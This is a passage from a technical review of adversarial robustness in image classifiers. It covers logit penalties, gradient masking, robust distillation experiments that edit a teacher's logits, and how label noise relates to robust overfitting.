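With more classes, the direction does change. The cross-entropy gradient weights each wrong class by its probability. When all the logits are close together, these probabilities are almost equal, so the attack pushes towards every wrong class instead of the nearest one. Suppose there are ten classes whose logits have orthogonal input gradients of equal length. An $\ell_2$ step that weights the nine wrong classes equally then closes each gap 75% as fast as a step aimed at one class closes that class's gap.

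Attacking the difference between the true class's logit and the largest other logit avoids this problem. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* tried both attacks on a CIFAR-10 network trained with noise and a smoothing of 0.95, for which the formula predicts a gap of only 0.42. Accuracy was 53.9% when PGD raised the cross-entropy but 40.7% when it lowered the logit difference. For the adversarially trained network, the two accuracies were close, at 45.8% and 46.9%.

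This effect is too small to explain the drop from 70.6% to 5.0% on MNIST, where Mosbach and colleagues kept the same loss and changed only the search. Their plots suggest a different cause. The loss of networks trained with squeezing or pairing had many local maxima around the test images, and a gradient attack can get stuck at these maxima.

A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose the gap falls from 1 to 0 over a distance of 1, with a ripple of height 0.02 that repeats every 0.06. The ripple hardly changes the gap, but its slope reaches 2 in either direction, compared with an overall slope of −1. At about a third of all points, a small step that reduces the gap therefore leads away from the decision boundary. A penalty would create this problem if it flattened the overall slope more than the ripples, but not if it shrank both by the same factor. Large steps can jump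 over the ripples, and restarts give an attack more chances to start near the boundary.

Gradients can also mislead when the surface is smooth. If a penalty pushes logits toward fixed values at the training images, a network can satisfy it by being flat around each image and steep further away. Suppose the gap at distance $r$ from an image is $G \tanh(3(1-r))$, which reaches zero at $r = 1$. Dividing the gap by its slope at the image gives an estimated distance of 34, whatever the value of $G$, because the estimate uses only the flat part and misses the steep drop.

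Small gradients near the data are therefore weak evidence of robustness, even when they are much smaller than the logit gaps. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* describes the network that Engstrom and colleagues attacked as having a "bumpier" loss surface and small gradients around the starting image.

### Detecting masked gradients

One warning sign is a much larger improvement against single-step attacks than against PGD. Summers and Dinneen found that a smoothing of just 0.01 raised accuracy under FGSM from 6.1% to 38.3%, while accuracy under PGD improved only gradually as they increased the smoothing. The squeezed CIFAR-10 network with 52.6% accuracy under PGD had 76.4% under FGSM, a difference of 24 points, compared with about 10 for the adversarially trained network.

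Mosbach and colleagues recommend searching over both the step size and the number of steps, then repeating the best attack from many random starting points. They plotted the final losses of 10,000 restarts on individual MNIST images. For some images, only a few starting points led to a loss high enough to guarantee a wrong answer. With one restart, or even ten, they would probably have counted those images as robust.

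A gradient-free attack can overestimate a network's robustness. SPSA estimates slopes from the network's outputs, but a single run left the squeezed MNIST network with 54.1% accuracy, compared with 5.0% for the strongest PGD attack. If the loss surface has many local maxima, a gradient-free attack can get stuck on them too.

*Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* reports two other common checks, both of which the network passed. An attack with an unlimited budget reduced accuracy to 0%, as it should if the attack works at all, and plots of the loss around eight images looked smooth. Yet accuracy fell 11 points when the number of PGD steps rose to 1,000, so passing these checks does not rule out a substantial overestimate of robustness.

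Counting the predictions an attack changes is a better test of robustness than measuring how much it raises the loss. In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) multiplied the last-layer weights of trained networks by factors from 0.25 to 50 and tracked the loss along the same attacks. With large factors, the loss barely changed for many steps and then jumped. This made the network look much more stable, although rescaling its logits could not have made it harder to fool.

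They also measured the curvature of the loss during an attack on the unscaled network. It peaked at the decision boundary and then fell almost to zero, because the attacked images ended up where the network was confidently wrong. The loss can therefore be flat around wrong answers as well as right ones.

### Adding logit penalties to adversarial training

Logit penalties sometimes help networks that also train on attacked images. Summers and Dinneen added squeezing to adversarial training and recovered slightly more than half the improvement that adversarial pairing gives under 10-step PGD. Too much squeezing came close to doing harm, and adding it to a network that already used pairing lowered accuracy at every strength.

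Mosbach and colleagues found that whether adversarial pairing improved accuracy under their strongest attacks depended on how the network was trained. When half the images in each training batch were attacked, pairing raised accuracy from 88.2% to 89.9% on MNIST and from 7.3% to 10.5% on CIFAR-10. When all the images were attacked, pairing lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 85.7% on MNIST and from 6.7% to 6.4% on CIFAR-10. They caution that even the gains might come from a distorted loss surface.

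One of their networks helps separate the effect of small logits from the effect of training on attacked images. It was trained to classify only unmodified images, and attacked images appeared only in the pairing penalty. Its accuracy under the strongest CIFAR-10 attack was 10.7%, compared with 1.7% for squeezing, which uses no attacked images. Both penalties shrink the logits, so the attacked images are the more likely source of the robustness.

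AutoAttack results suggest that pairing has some real benefit. Ngnawé and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods and measured robust accuracy at 8/255 of 40.2% for adversarial pairing and 36.9% for plain adversarial training. Clean accuracy was 80.4% with pairing and 81.9% with plain adversarial training.

A more recent penalty, from Yin and Ruan's *Boosting Adversarial Training via Fisher-Rao Norm-based Regularization*, treats correctly classified and misclassified training images differently. It is based on the distance between the true class's logit and the others. In the first epoch, it lowers this distance on correct images relative to errors. In the last epochs it does the reverse, which favours confident correct answers and low-confidence errors. Seguin and colleagues' model also favours small gaps on errors, but it predicts that large gaps on correct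 images make a network more fragile. In practice, Yin and Ruan's penalty acts on the spread of the wrong classes' probabilities, which is easier to optimise. Their full method also includes a form of adversarial pairing.

Yin and Ruan added it to three kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with a million generated images. Of these, TRADES balances clean accuracy against stable outputs, and MART treats misclassified images differently from the rest. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for a small and a wide network.

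| Method | 40-step PGD, small | 40-step PGD, wide | AutoAttack, small | AutoAttack, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | +0.5 | +0.4 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| TRADES with squared error | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| MART | +3.2 | +3.1 | +0.2 | +1.0 |

Most of MART's improvement under PGD disappears under AutoAttack, and TRADES goes from a small gain under PGD to a small loss under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy, which the method was mainly meant to improve, rose in all six cases, by 0.3 to 2.3 points.

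## Testing the effect of errors by correcting a teacher network

A network can acquire much of another network's robustness by learning to reproduce the other's logits on unmodified images. Seguin and colleagues used this to test whether training errors affect robustness. A student trained on only a robust teacher's largest logit for each image was still somewhat robust. When they also corrected the teacher's errors, the robustness vanished, which they took as evidence that training errors help make a network robust. The errors do seem to matter, more likely because the teacher's wrong answers contain information about which images a robust network treats as similar than because of the shielding in the solvable model. Correcting an error leaves that model's prediction unchanged, so shielding would not account for the lost robustness.

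### Why distillation is a useful test

Adversarial training changes a network's logits, gradients and errors together, so a comparison with a standard network cannot isolate the effect of any one of them. Distillation can, because a researcher can edit the teacher's logits before the student trains on them. The student never trains on attacked images, so if it is robust and a network with standard training is not, the difference must come from the teacher's logits.

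*Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019) showed that training a student on a teacher's unedited outputs can pass on most of the teacher's robustness. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 teacher had 44.46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD. A student with the same architecture reached 40.13%, and a MobileNetV2 student with about a fifth as many weights reached 38.21%. Students of a standard teacher had 0%.

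This works even though the teacher's outputs specify only the logits, while the smallest perturbation that flips a prediction depends on both the logit gap and its gradient. A student that matches the teacher at many nearby points must also have similar slopes between them. Goldblum and colleagues found that randomly flipping and cropping the training images, which gives the student more points to match, raised its robust accuracy from 32.05% to 38.21%.

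Seguin and colleagues used their epoch-40 CIFAR-10 network as the teacher and another ResNet-18 as the student. The teacher had 41.5% robust accuracy and a training error rate of 19.6%. The student minimised the absolute differences between its logits and the teacher's, which passed on more robustness than matching the softmax probabilities. A teacher's logits for an image vary with the random crop and the other images in the batch, so the researchers averaged them to get one fixed target per image, which they could then edit.

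### Editing the logits

With unedited targets, the student's robust accuracy was almost three quarters of the teacher's. Seguin and colleagues then kept the $k$ largest logits of each image in place and shuffled the others among the remaining classes. Keeping seven logits preserved about 99% of the student's robust accuracy, and keeping three preserved almost 80%. Replacing the other logits with their average instead of shuffling them gave similar results.

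With only the largest logit in place, the student still had 13.3% robust accuracy. This could come from the teacher's confidence, which varies from image to image, or from the wrong classes it chose for misclassified images. To find out which, the researchers corrected each error by swapping the logits of the wrong class and the correct class. If a cat image had a logit of 3 for dog and 0.5 for cat, the corrected target had 3 for cat and 0.5 for dog. The swap keeps the teacher's confidence but removes the information about which wrong class it chose.

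| Targets for the student | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 75.2% | 30.4% |
| Largest logit in place, the rest shuffled | 77.6% | 13.3% |
| The same, with the teacher's errors corrected | 92.1% | 0.1% |
| Robust teacher's values in a standard teacher's class order | 87.9% | 0.0% |

The drop from 13.3% to 0.1% is far larger than the variation between random seeds, which had a standard deviation of 2.0 points for the uncorrected student.

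For the last row, the researchers gave the robust teacher's largest value to the standard teacher's first choice, the second largest to its second choice, and so on. A standard network classifies most of its training images correctly, so this edit also removes most of the robust teacher's errors. Its failure is therefore expected given the result with corrected errors, but it does show that a standard network's ranking of the wrong classes cannot replace the missing information.

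The swap came after the shuffle, so the corrected targets contained no information about wrong classes. If the other logits were left in place, the student could still learn about wrong classes from images the teacher classifies correctly, and it might then stay robust without any errors.

### What the solvable model predicts

In the solvable model, each training image adds to the shrinkage through its coefficient $\Omega_\nu$ and the squared differences between all pairs of its logits. The sum of these squares depends on the logit values but not on which class has which value. For three classes with logits 4, 1 and 0, the squared differences are 9, 16 and 1, which add up to 26. Swapping the first two logits reorders these terms without changing their total. The model assumes that the number $\lambda$ in the ridge formula stays constant, in which case the coefficients $\Omega_\nu$ depend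 only on the images.

The model therefore predicts the same shrinkage for all four rows of the table, while the measured robust accuracies range from 30.4% to zero. Every edit also preserves the logit gap of every target, so an error with flat logits still has flat logits after the swap, and any shielding it provided should have remained.

This prediction uses the form of the model that averages over the attacked image's class. Without the averaging, moving a large logit from dog to cat reduces the shrinkage for attacked dogs and increases it for attacked cats. With the normaliser restored, the shrinkage for each class is proportional to the square root of $\sum_\nu \Omega_\nu D_\nu^2$, where $D_\nu$ is again image $\nu$'s logit for that class minus the average of its others. A swap doesn't change the total of these sums over all classes, so it changes the average shrinkage only if it makes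 the sums more equal or less equal. Suppose every target has one high logit and nine equal low ones, all coefficients are the same, and the teacher chooses five classes 10% too often and the other five 10% too rarely. Correcting the teacher would then raise the average shrinkage by only 0.1%.

Because the model gives errors and correct answers different surrogates, one could also recompute the surrogate logits after the correction. With a largest logit of 3.5, surrogate errors contribute more than surrogate correct answers. The model would then predict that the corrected student is more robust, which is the opposite of what happened.

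All this applies to the targets. The student's logits could differ from them, because a student may fit some targets better than others. Measuring the student's logits would show how much they differ.

The model omits terms that combine different training images, and these terms do depend on which class has which logit. If two similar images both have a high dog logit, a linear map can be nearly flat between them. If a correction moves one image's high logit from dog to cat, the map has to change over a short distance. A fuller linear model might therefore predict that corrections hurt, but because of how labels relate to image similarity, not because of shielding by small gaps.

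### What a student can learn from errors

A network's wrong answers can contain a lot of information. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, relabelled the training images with its predictions and kept only the images it got wrong. A new network trained on these 18,768 mislabelled images reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set, where guessing would give 10%. In another experiment, a digit classifier labelled pictures of clothing as digits, and a network trained on those pictures and labels recognised 91% of real digits.

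Wallace describes this as a form of distillation. In a reply, Ilyas and colleagues argue that the labels show which features the first network relied on. A moderately accurate network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse on grass as a frog. A second network trained on such labels would learn the same association, which often gives the right answer.

Wallace measured only clean accuracy, but the same reasoning can explain why the swap removed robustness. Suppose a brittle feature, which a small perturbation can reverse, indicates the true class of 95% of images, while robust features always indicate the teacher's chosen class. Before the correction, the robust features agree with all the targets, while the brittle feature agrees with at most about 77% of them if its failures are unrelated to the teacher's errors. After the correction, the brittle feature agrees with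 95% and the robust features with only 80.4%. The student can now fit its targets better by relying on the brittle feature, which raises its clean accuracy and makes it vulnerable.

Both changes appeared in the experiment, where clean accuracy rose from 77.6% to 92.1% as robust accuracy disappeared. Goldblum and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they added the true labels to the MobileNetV2 student's loss. Giving the true labels a weight of 1% raised clean accuracy from 76.86% to 82.93% and lowered robust accuracy from 38.21% to 28.36%. At a weight of 5%, clean accuracy was 91.58% and robust accuracy was 9.65%. True labels also raise the student's confidence on images that the teacher classifies correctly, so this test isolates the effect of the errors less well than the swap does.

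The corrected student also seems to compute different features from the early layers on. Seguin and colleagues measured, layer by layer, how well linear boundaries could separate the attacked copies of one image from those of another. In students with corrected or hybrid targets, the attacked copies spread out in the early layers, and separability fell almost to the level of a standard network.

An error could contain information about two classes in general (cats resemble dogs) or about one image (this cat resembles a dog). Some evidence favours the second. Two robust networks rank the classes similarly for the same image. But Seguin and colleagues found that for different images of the same class, rankings from robust networks agreed less than those from standard ones, so they depend more on the individual image. Images with similar logits in a robust network also tend to have similar colours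 and shapes, even when they belong to different classes.

A further edit could test this directly by replacing the wrong class in each error with a class drawn at random from the teacher's usual confusions for that true class. This would preserve the general resemblance between classes but remove the information each error carries about its particular image. If the student then lost its robustness, it would mean that the robustness depends on the information about individual images.

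### Confident labels on hard images

The swap also gives the student confident labels for images that are hard for a robust network to classify, and such labels may do harm by themselves. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with six robust training methods and ten random seeds each. All 60 networks misclassified the same 5,217 training images. For a much larger architecture, the number was 1,559, so the images are hard partly because the network's capacity is limited.

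Lee and Chung also analysed a two-layer student that cannot represent the one robust feature that identifies the hard images. If the teacher labels these images confidently, the student can fit the labels only by memorising random noise in individual images. An attacker can exploit the memorised patterns, and Lee and Chung prove that the error under attack then stays at about 50% or more, even on new easy images. If the teacher is uncertain about the hard images, the student does not memorise the noise and its error under attack approaches zero.

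Across five distillation methods, students averaged 40.68% AutoAttack accuracy when their teacher was confident on the hard images and 50.59% when it was uncertain about them. The two teachers were different networks, so they may have differed in other relevant ways.

Memorised noise does not explain the 2021 result well, though. Lee and Chung's students trained on attacked images, where the brittle features are unreliable, but the student with corrected targets trained on clean images. Its accuracy on new clean images rose by 14.5 points. Memorised noise would not help with new images, so this student must have learned useful but brittle features.

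Correcting the teacher can even help when the student trains on attacked images. Park and Min (2024), in *Dynamic Guidance Adversarial Distillation with Enhanced Teacher Knowledge*, use the same kind of swap on probabilities in a method meant to improve both clean and robust accuracy. Their student trains on attacked versions of the images that the teacher classifies correctly and on clean versions of the others. *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* (2022) found that students of a robust teacher did best when they mostly followed the teacher but also gave the true labels a little weight. Training on attacked images directly penalises reliance on brittle features, so the teacher's errors may not be needed to discourage it.

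True labels do not always help in this setting. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, mixed them into one robust teacher's outputs in increasing amounts. The more they added, the more the student's predictions on attacked images depended on the particular training data, and robust overfitting increased.

### Which teachers pass on their robustness

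A teacher's robustness does not reliably predict its student's. In the 2021 experiments, students had nearly 40% robust accuracy when the teacher came from epoch 20 of adversarial training, but 0% when it came from epoch 200, although the late teacher was still robust. Seguin and colleagues attribute this to the late teacher's large logit gaps on training images. But a late teacher also makes fewer errors on its training images, because it has fitted more of them. The swap destroyed robustness without changing any logit gaps, which suggests that having fewer errors could be enough to explain the failure.

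Goldblum and colleagues found a similar failure with a larger teacher, a wide ResNet with 45.75% robust accuracy. Its MobileNetV2 student had only 5.46% robust accuracy, but the student's clean accuracy was 92.49%, eight points above the teacher's. This is close to the result with corrected errors, perhaps because the larger teacher made few errors on its training images.

Training the student on attacked images reduces the problem but does not remove it. In Lee and Chung's 2025 comparison, a teacher with 73.71% AutoAttack accuracy produced a student with 44.07%, while a teacher with 56.94% produced one with 52.21%. The stronger teacher gave confident outputs even on images attacked to fool the student. Only 20% of those attacks also worked on it, compared with 98% for the weaker teacher.

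Clean distillation can also fail almost completely. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, used a seven-layer network as both teacher and student and matched the softmax probabilities. At a budget of 8/255, AutoAttack accuracy fell from 42.48% for the teacher to 0.52% for the student. At 2/255, it fell from 72.41% to 30.72%. Training the student on attacked images instead gave 41.64% at 8/255. The edits of 2021 therefore show only what matters in a set-up where clean distillation works.

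Some apparent successes may be gradient masking. *Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching* (2022) repeated clean distillation with a temperature of 30, dividing all logits by 30 before the softmax during training. The students looked robust when the attack omitted this division, because the undivided logits made the gradients vanish. When the attack included it, their accuracy fell to 20.89% with one teacher and 2.83% with another.

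This cannot explain all the robustness in the original experiments. Goldblum and colleagues also trained a student at a temperature of 1, where dividing by the temperature has no effect, and it still had 35.44% robust accuracy. Seguin and colleagues matched the logits directly, and one of their attacks used a ratio of logit differences, which does not depend on the logit scale.

Students trained on clean images can gain more robustness if they match more than the teacher's outputs. *Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching* also trained students to match the features in the teacher's second-to-last layer. Their robust accuracy was 46% to 47%, close to the 48.49% of an adversarially trained network. In *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021) had students match both the teacher's outputs and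 the input gradients of the teacher's loss. On CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy from 5.97% to 17.81%, even though half the weight in the original loss was on the true labels.

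## What happens when a network fits its last training errors

Some training labels are wrong, which gives a simpler explanation than the shielding formula for why training errors can accompany robustness. A network that fits a wrong label gives a wrong answer at that image and usually in a region around it, and an attacker can push nearby images into that region. A network that doesn't fit the label has no such region, but its correct answer counts as a training error. Both the error and the robustness come from not memorising the wrong label. Fitting wrong labels probably also explains part of the robustness that networks lose late in adversarial training.

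### Why fitting wrong labels creates vulnerable inputs

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, proved that under certain conditions every classifier that fits all its training labels is vulnerable. Each label is wrong with probability $\eta$, independently of the input. The theorem also assumes that there are $k$ balls of radius $\rho$ (a ball contains all inputs within that distance of its centre) with three properties:

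- Together, the balls contain at least a share $c_1$ of the data.
- Each ball contains at least a share $c_2/k$.
- All inputs in the same ball have the same true class.

Suppose the number of training examples $m$ satisfies

$$m \ge \frac{k}{\eta c_2} \ln\frac{k}{\delta}$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, any classifier that fits all $m$ labels then has an adversarial error of at least $c_1$ at a budget of $2\rho$.

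In the proof, each training example has probability at least $\eta c_2/k$ of landing in a given ball with a wrong label. The chance that none of the $m$ examples does so is at most $\delta/k$, so all $k$ balls contain a mislabelled example with probability at least $1-\delta$. Every input in a ball is then within $2\rho$ of a mislabelled example, where the classifier gives the wrong answer.

For example, suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true class changes at 0.5. A tenth of the labels are wrong and the budget is 0.1. Ten intervals of length 0.1 meet the conditions with $c_1 = c_2 = 1$. The formula then requires 530 examples, about 53 of them mislabelled, for 95% certainty that every input is vulnerable. The test error can still be zero, because the classifier may be wrong only at the mislabelled points, and a new random input almost never lands on one.

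Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, removed the assumptions about equally heavy balls and single classes. Take any closed, bounded region that contains a share $\mu$ of the data, and let $N$ be the number of balls of radius $\rho/2$ needed to cover it. If

$$m \ge \frac{8N}{\mu\eta} \ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

then at least $\mu/4$ of all inputs are vulnerable at budget $\rho$. One factor of two comes from considering only the more common class in the region. The other comes from keeping only the balls heavy enough to receive a wrong label, which together hold at least half of that class. In the small case, the formula requires 4,800 examples and guarantees that 25% of inputs are vulnerable, so the weaker assumptions have a price.

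For images, the required number of examples is too large to collect. Covering a cube in $d$ dimensions at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1 takes $10^d$ balls. For MNIST, with 784 pixels and a budget of 0.2, the number has hundreds of digits.

Paleka and Sanyal also proved that no theorem this general can do much better. If the data lie evenly on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, some classifier fits $1.01^d$ examples, including all the wrong labels, and the share of vulnerable inputs still goes to zero as $d$ grows. This classifier is correct everywhere except at the mislabelled examples. Random points on a sphere of radius 1 are about 1.4 apart, so an attacker with a budget below 0.25 can almost never move an input onto a mislabelled example. For the dimension of a CIFAR-10 image, $1.01^d$ is about 19 trillion.

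Real networks probably cannot make such tiny exceptions. Paleka and Sanyal flipped 10% of the labels on 50 training points and trained a small network on them. Each point had three coordinates. The class depended on the first, and the third hardly varied. For inputs like the training data, a shift of 0.04 within the plane of the first two coordinates could change the prediction only near a mislabelled point. But a shift of 0.04 along the third coordinate could change it for almost every input, because the network's exceptions spread out where there was no training data.

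### Errors on training images and errors on new images

When a network is counted as wrong on a mislabelled training image, its answer is correct, but an error on a new image usually means that other inputs are vulnerable too. Sanyal and colleagues allow the attacker to leave the input unchanged, so under their definition the adversarial error is always at least as large as the test error.

In many dimensions, it can be far larger. Suppose the data are spread evenly over the unit sphere in 3,072 dimensions and a classifier is wrong on 1% of them. At least half of all inputs are then within 0.042 of an error, about 3% of the typical distance between two inputs. This holds wherever the errors are, because almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any region that contains a noticeable share of it. A finite set of training examples takes up no share of the sphere, so the classifier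 with isolated exceptions can be robust. Photographs do not fill a sphere evenly, so the 0.042 figure does not apply to them.

Many training errors of robust networks are real errors, however, and these have a cost. Sanyal and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with increasing $\ell_2$ budgets:

| Training budget | Error rate on clean training images | Error rate on clean test images |
|---|---|---|
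| 0 (standard training) | 0.02% | 4.75% |
| 0.25 | 2.77% | 7.23% |
| 1.0 | 13.97% | 18.38% |

Sanyal and colleagues found pairs of nearly identical images, one in the training set and one in the test set, that a robust network misclassified and a standard network got right. Such images belong to rare kinds, like an unusual breed of cat. They measured rarity by self-influence, which is how much less likely a network is to classify an image correctly if that image was not in its training set. The training images that robust networks got wrong had higher self-influence than the average for their class.

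A training algorithm cannot distinguish a rare image with a correct label from an ordinary image with a wrong one, since in both cases the label differs from those of similar images. A network that fits neither avoids wrong answers on images close to the mislabelled one but loses accuracy on new images like the rare one.

### Experiments with wrong labels

Sanyal and colleagues tested the argument on a dataset made from two MNIST images, a zero and a one. They made 4,000 copies with random noise added, flipped some of the labels and trained a fully connected network. When the noise was weak, the copies were too similar for the network to memorise the flipped labels, so training error was high, but test and adversarial error were low. With stronger noise, the network fitted every label. At the highest noise level, test error stayed near zero over a range of flip rates, but adversarial error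 rose sharply.

Successful attacks moved images close to mislabelled examples of the other class, as measured by the features in the network's second-to-last layer. Far fewer attacks also succeeded at iteration 20, when the network had fitted the correct labels but not the flipped ones, than at iteration 160, when it had fitted both.

One experiment replaced 15% of the labels in the full MNIST training set with random ones. A standard network fitted all the labels. An adversarially trained network made 997 training errors, 994 of them on images with random labels. About 9,000 of the 60,000 labels were random, and roughly 8,100 of those would have been wrong, the rest matching the true label by chance. The adversarially trained network therefore still memorised nearly nine out of ten wrong labels.

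Human labelling errors harm adversarial robustness less than random ones. Paleka and Sanyal trained ResNet-34 until it fitted every label in versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that human annotators had relabelled by majority vote. About 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels and 40% of the CIFAR-100 labels were wrong. On both datasets, the same share of uniformly random errors led to a higher adversarial error. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on the human labels was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels.

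Human labelling errors tend to fall on rare images, so fitting them makes few neighbouring images vulnerable. Paleka and Sanyal proved that the location of errors can matter greatly, using an example in which half the data belong to a few common groups and half to many rare ones. If the wrong labels fall only in the rare groups, a classifier can fit them all and remain almost perfectly robust, but if the same share of errors is spread uniformly, every classifier that fits them is vulnerable. Uniform errors are close to the worst case. With twice the attack budget and a training set larger by a logarithmic factor, they make at least half as many inputs vulnerable as errors placed by an adversary.

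Wrong labels can't be the main reason standard networks are fragile. Replacing the original CIFAR-10 labels with noisier human ones hardly changed robustness, and a standard network trained on the original labels already has no robust accuracy at 8/255. Sanyal and colleagues also say that removing wrong labels is not enough, and blame the overly simple decision boundaries that standard training produces.

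### The late fall in robust accuracy

In adversarial training, robust accuracy on new images peaks and then falls, while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. Rice and colleagues named this robust overfitting and found it on four datasets. Converted from error rates, their results for $\ell_\infty$ attacks are:

| Data | Budget | Robust accuracy, peak | Robust accuracy, end | Clean accuracy, same two points |
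|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8%, 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1%, 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7%, 54.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0%, 49.5% |

Except on ImageNet, clean accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy fell, so someone watching only clean accuracy would have seen no reason to stop training.

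On CIFAR-10, robustness began to fall shortly after the first learning-rate cut at epoch 100. More gradual learning-rate schedules made the curve smoother but did not prevent the fall. Larger networks were more robust but also lost robustness late in training.

The simplest remedy is to stop training at peak robust accuracy, which a separate validation set can identify. For a small CIFAR-10 network, early stopping gave 53.1% robust accuracy. Without early stopping, the best of the usual methods against overfitting were masking out part of each image, which ended at 51.2%, blending pairs of images, at 50.9%, and weight decay, at 44.8%. Only extra unlabelled images combined with early stopping did clearly better, at 59.8%. Early stopping also made plain adversarial training as robust as TRADES, a method researchers had considered a substantial improvement over it.

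### Wrong labels that the attack creates

CIFAR-10 has too few wrong labels to explain a fall of eight points in any obvious way. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, argue that adversarial training creates more wrong labels. An attack changes the image and may make it more ambiguous, but the image keeps its label. If each attacked frog image had only a 90% probability of being a frog, labelling all of them "frog" would be like having 10% wrong labels.

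Dong and colleagues derive a lower bound on the share of wrong labels:

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}(1-q)\frac{\sigma_m}{L} - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}\sigma_M - \text{a sampling term}$$

Here $q$ is the data quality, meaning the average true probability of the assigned label, and $L$ is an upper limit on how steeply that probability changes. The smallest and largest curvatures of the probability near an image are $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$. For small budgets $\varepsilon$, the bound grows with $\varepsilon$ and shrinks as $q$ increases.

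The bound only weakly supports the claim that real attacks create wrong labels. It requires $\sigma_m$ to be positive, so the probability must curve upwards in every direction, which is impossible at an image where it is at its maximum. If all images were unmistakable, $q$ would be 1 and the bound would not guarantee any wrong labels. Attacks at 8/255 also rarely change what a person sees.

Their experiments are more convincing. In one, they attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using an adversarially trained network, and then ran standard training on this fixed set. At a budget of 16/255, test error fell and then rose. It did not rise when they trained on the original images, or on images with random noise as large as 80/255. The attacked images therefore cause overfitting even when the attacker no longer responds to the network. But this could happen even if the labels are correct, because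 an attack also weakens the features that support the correct label, and the network may then have to memorise other details to fit that label.

Dong and colleagues also trained a large network for far longer than usual, and its robust test error began to fall a second time after about 1,000 epochs. Standard networks show this second fall, called double descent, mainly when many training labels are wrong. Rice and colleagues had compared networks of different sizes and treated double descent and robust overfitting as separate phenomena.

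If wrong labels cause the fall, improving them should prevent it. Dong and colleagues trained one network adversarially and used its softened probabilities to relabel the attacked images for a second network. On CIFAR-10, each new label was a weighted average of these probabilities (80%) and the original label (20%). They chose the amount of softening and the weighting by minimising the loss on validation images.

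| Data | Original labels, peak and end | New labels, peak and end |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.35%, 41.42% | 49.05%, 48.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.79%, 19.75% | 26.36%, 26.24% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 17.20%, 15.40% | 18.29%, 18.39% |

These are AutoAttack accuracies, so gradient masking is an unlikely explanation. The new labels removed almost all of the fall and also preserved many of the first network's errors. Because the first network's predictions have a weight of 80% in the new labels, a wrong class still has the highest probability whenever the first network rated it more than 25 percentage points above the true class. The second network therefore never has to fit the original labels of the hardest images. Soft labels also limit confidence on all the other images, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of wrong labels.

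### Other explanations for the fall

Most other explanations also involve memorisation but differ on what the network memorises. *Soften to Defend* (2024) estimated how much information about noisy labels the weights contain and found that it grows late in adversarial training. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) describes research that attributes the problem to rare images resembling another class. Memorising these images hardly improves robustness and blurs the boundary between the classes.

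Lee and Chung attribute the loss of robustness late in training to patterns of noise in individual training images. They examined test images that a network classified robustly when its robustness peaked but not at the end of training. The final network still classified these images correctly without an attack, but its accuracy on them collapsed as the attack budget grew. It had apparently kept the useful features but moved its decision boundary closer to these images.

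*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) instead looks for the cause in features that different classes share. It also reports that the fall on CIFAR-10 is much smaller at a budget of 2/255 than at larger budgets. Dong and colleagues' bound predicts this, but so does any explanation in which stronger attacks make images harder to fit.

The training objective may matter too. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that robust overfitting disappears when the attacker maximises the lead of a wrong class's score over the true class's, instead of maximising the cross-entropy. If this holds generally, wrong labels alone do not make robust overfitting inevitable, because changing the attacker's objective does not correct them.

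Researchers have not settled on one cause. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists further candidates, including robust learning's need for more data and the instability of training.

### Changing how a network trains on its errors

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, tested whether misclassified training images matter. They trained an eight-layer network adversarially on CIFAR-10, then collected the 13% of training images that it misclassified without an attack and, for comparison, an equal number that it classified correctly. They then retrained the network several times, each time treating one of the two sets differently.

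- When they left the misclassified images unattacked during training, robust accuracy dropped drastically. Doing the same to the correctly classified set had only a slight effect.
- When they attacked the misclassified images with FGSM instead of ten-step PGD, robust accuracy barely changed. The weaker attack did some harm when they used it on the correctly classified set.
- When they added a penalty for differences between the outputs on clean and attacked copies, robust accuracy rose with either set, but more with the misclassified images.

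The first result shows that training on these images can do great harm, but it does not show that misclassifying them protects the network. A network can fit a hard image more easily when the image is not attacked, because the network can then use brittle features. In the experiment with the corrected teacher, the student also had to learn the right labels of hard images without seeing attacks. Wang and colleagues conclude that misclassified images, unlike correctly classified ones, cannot be removed without loss, but they left the images in the training set with their labels rather than removing them.

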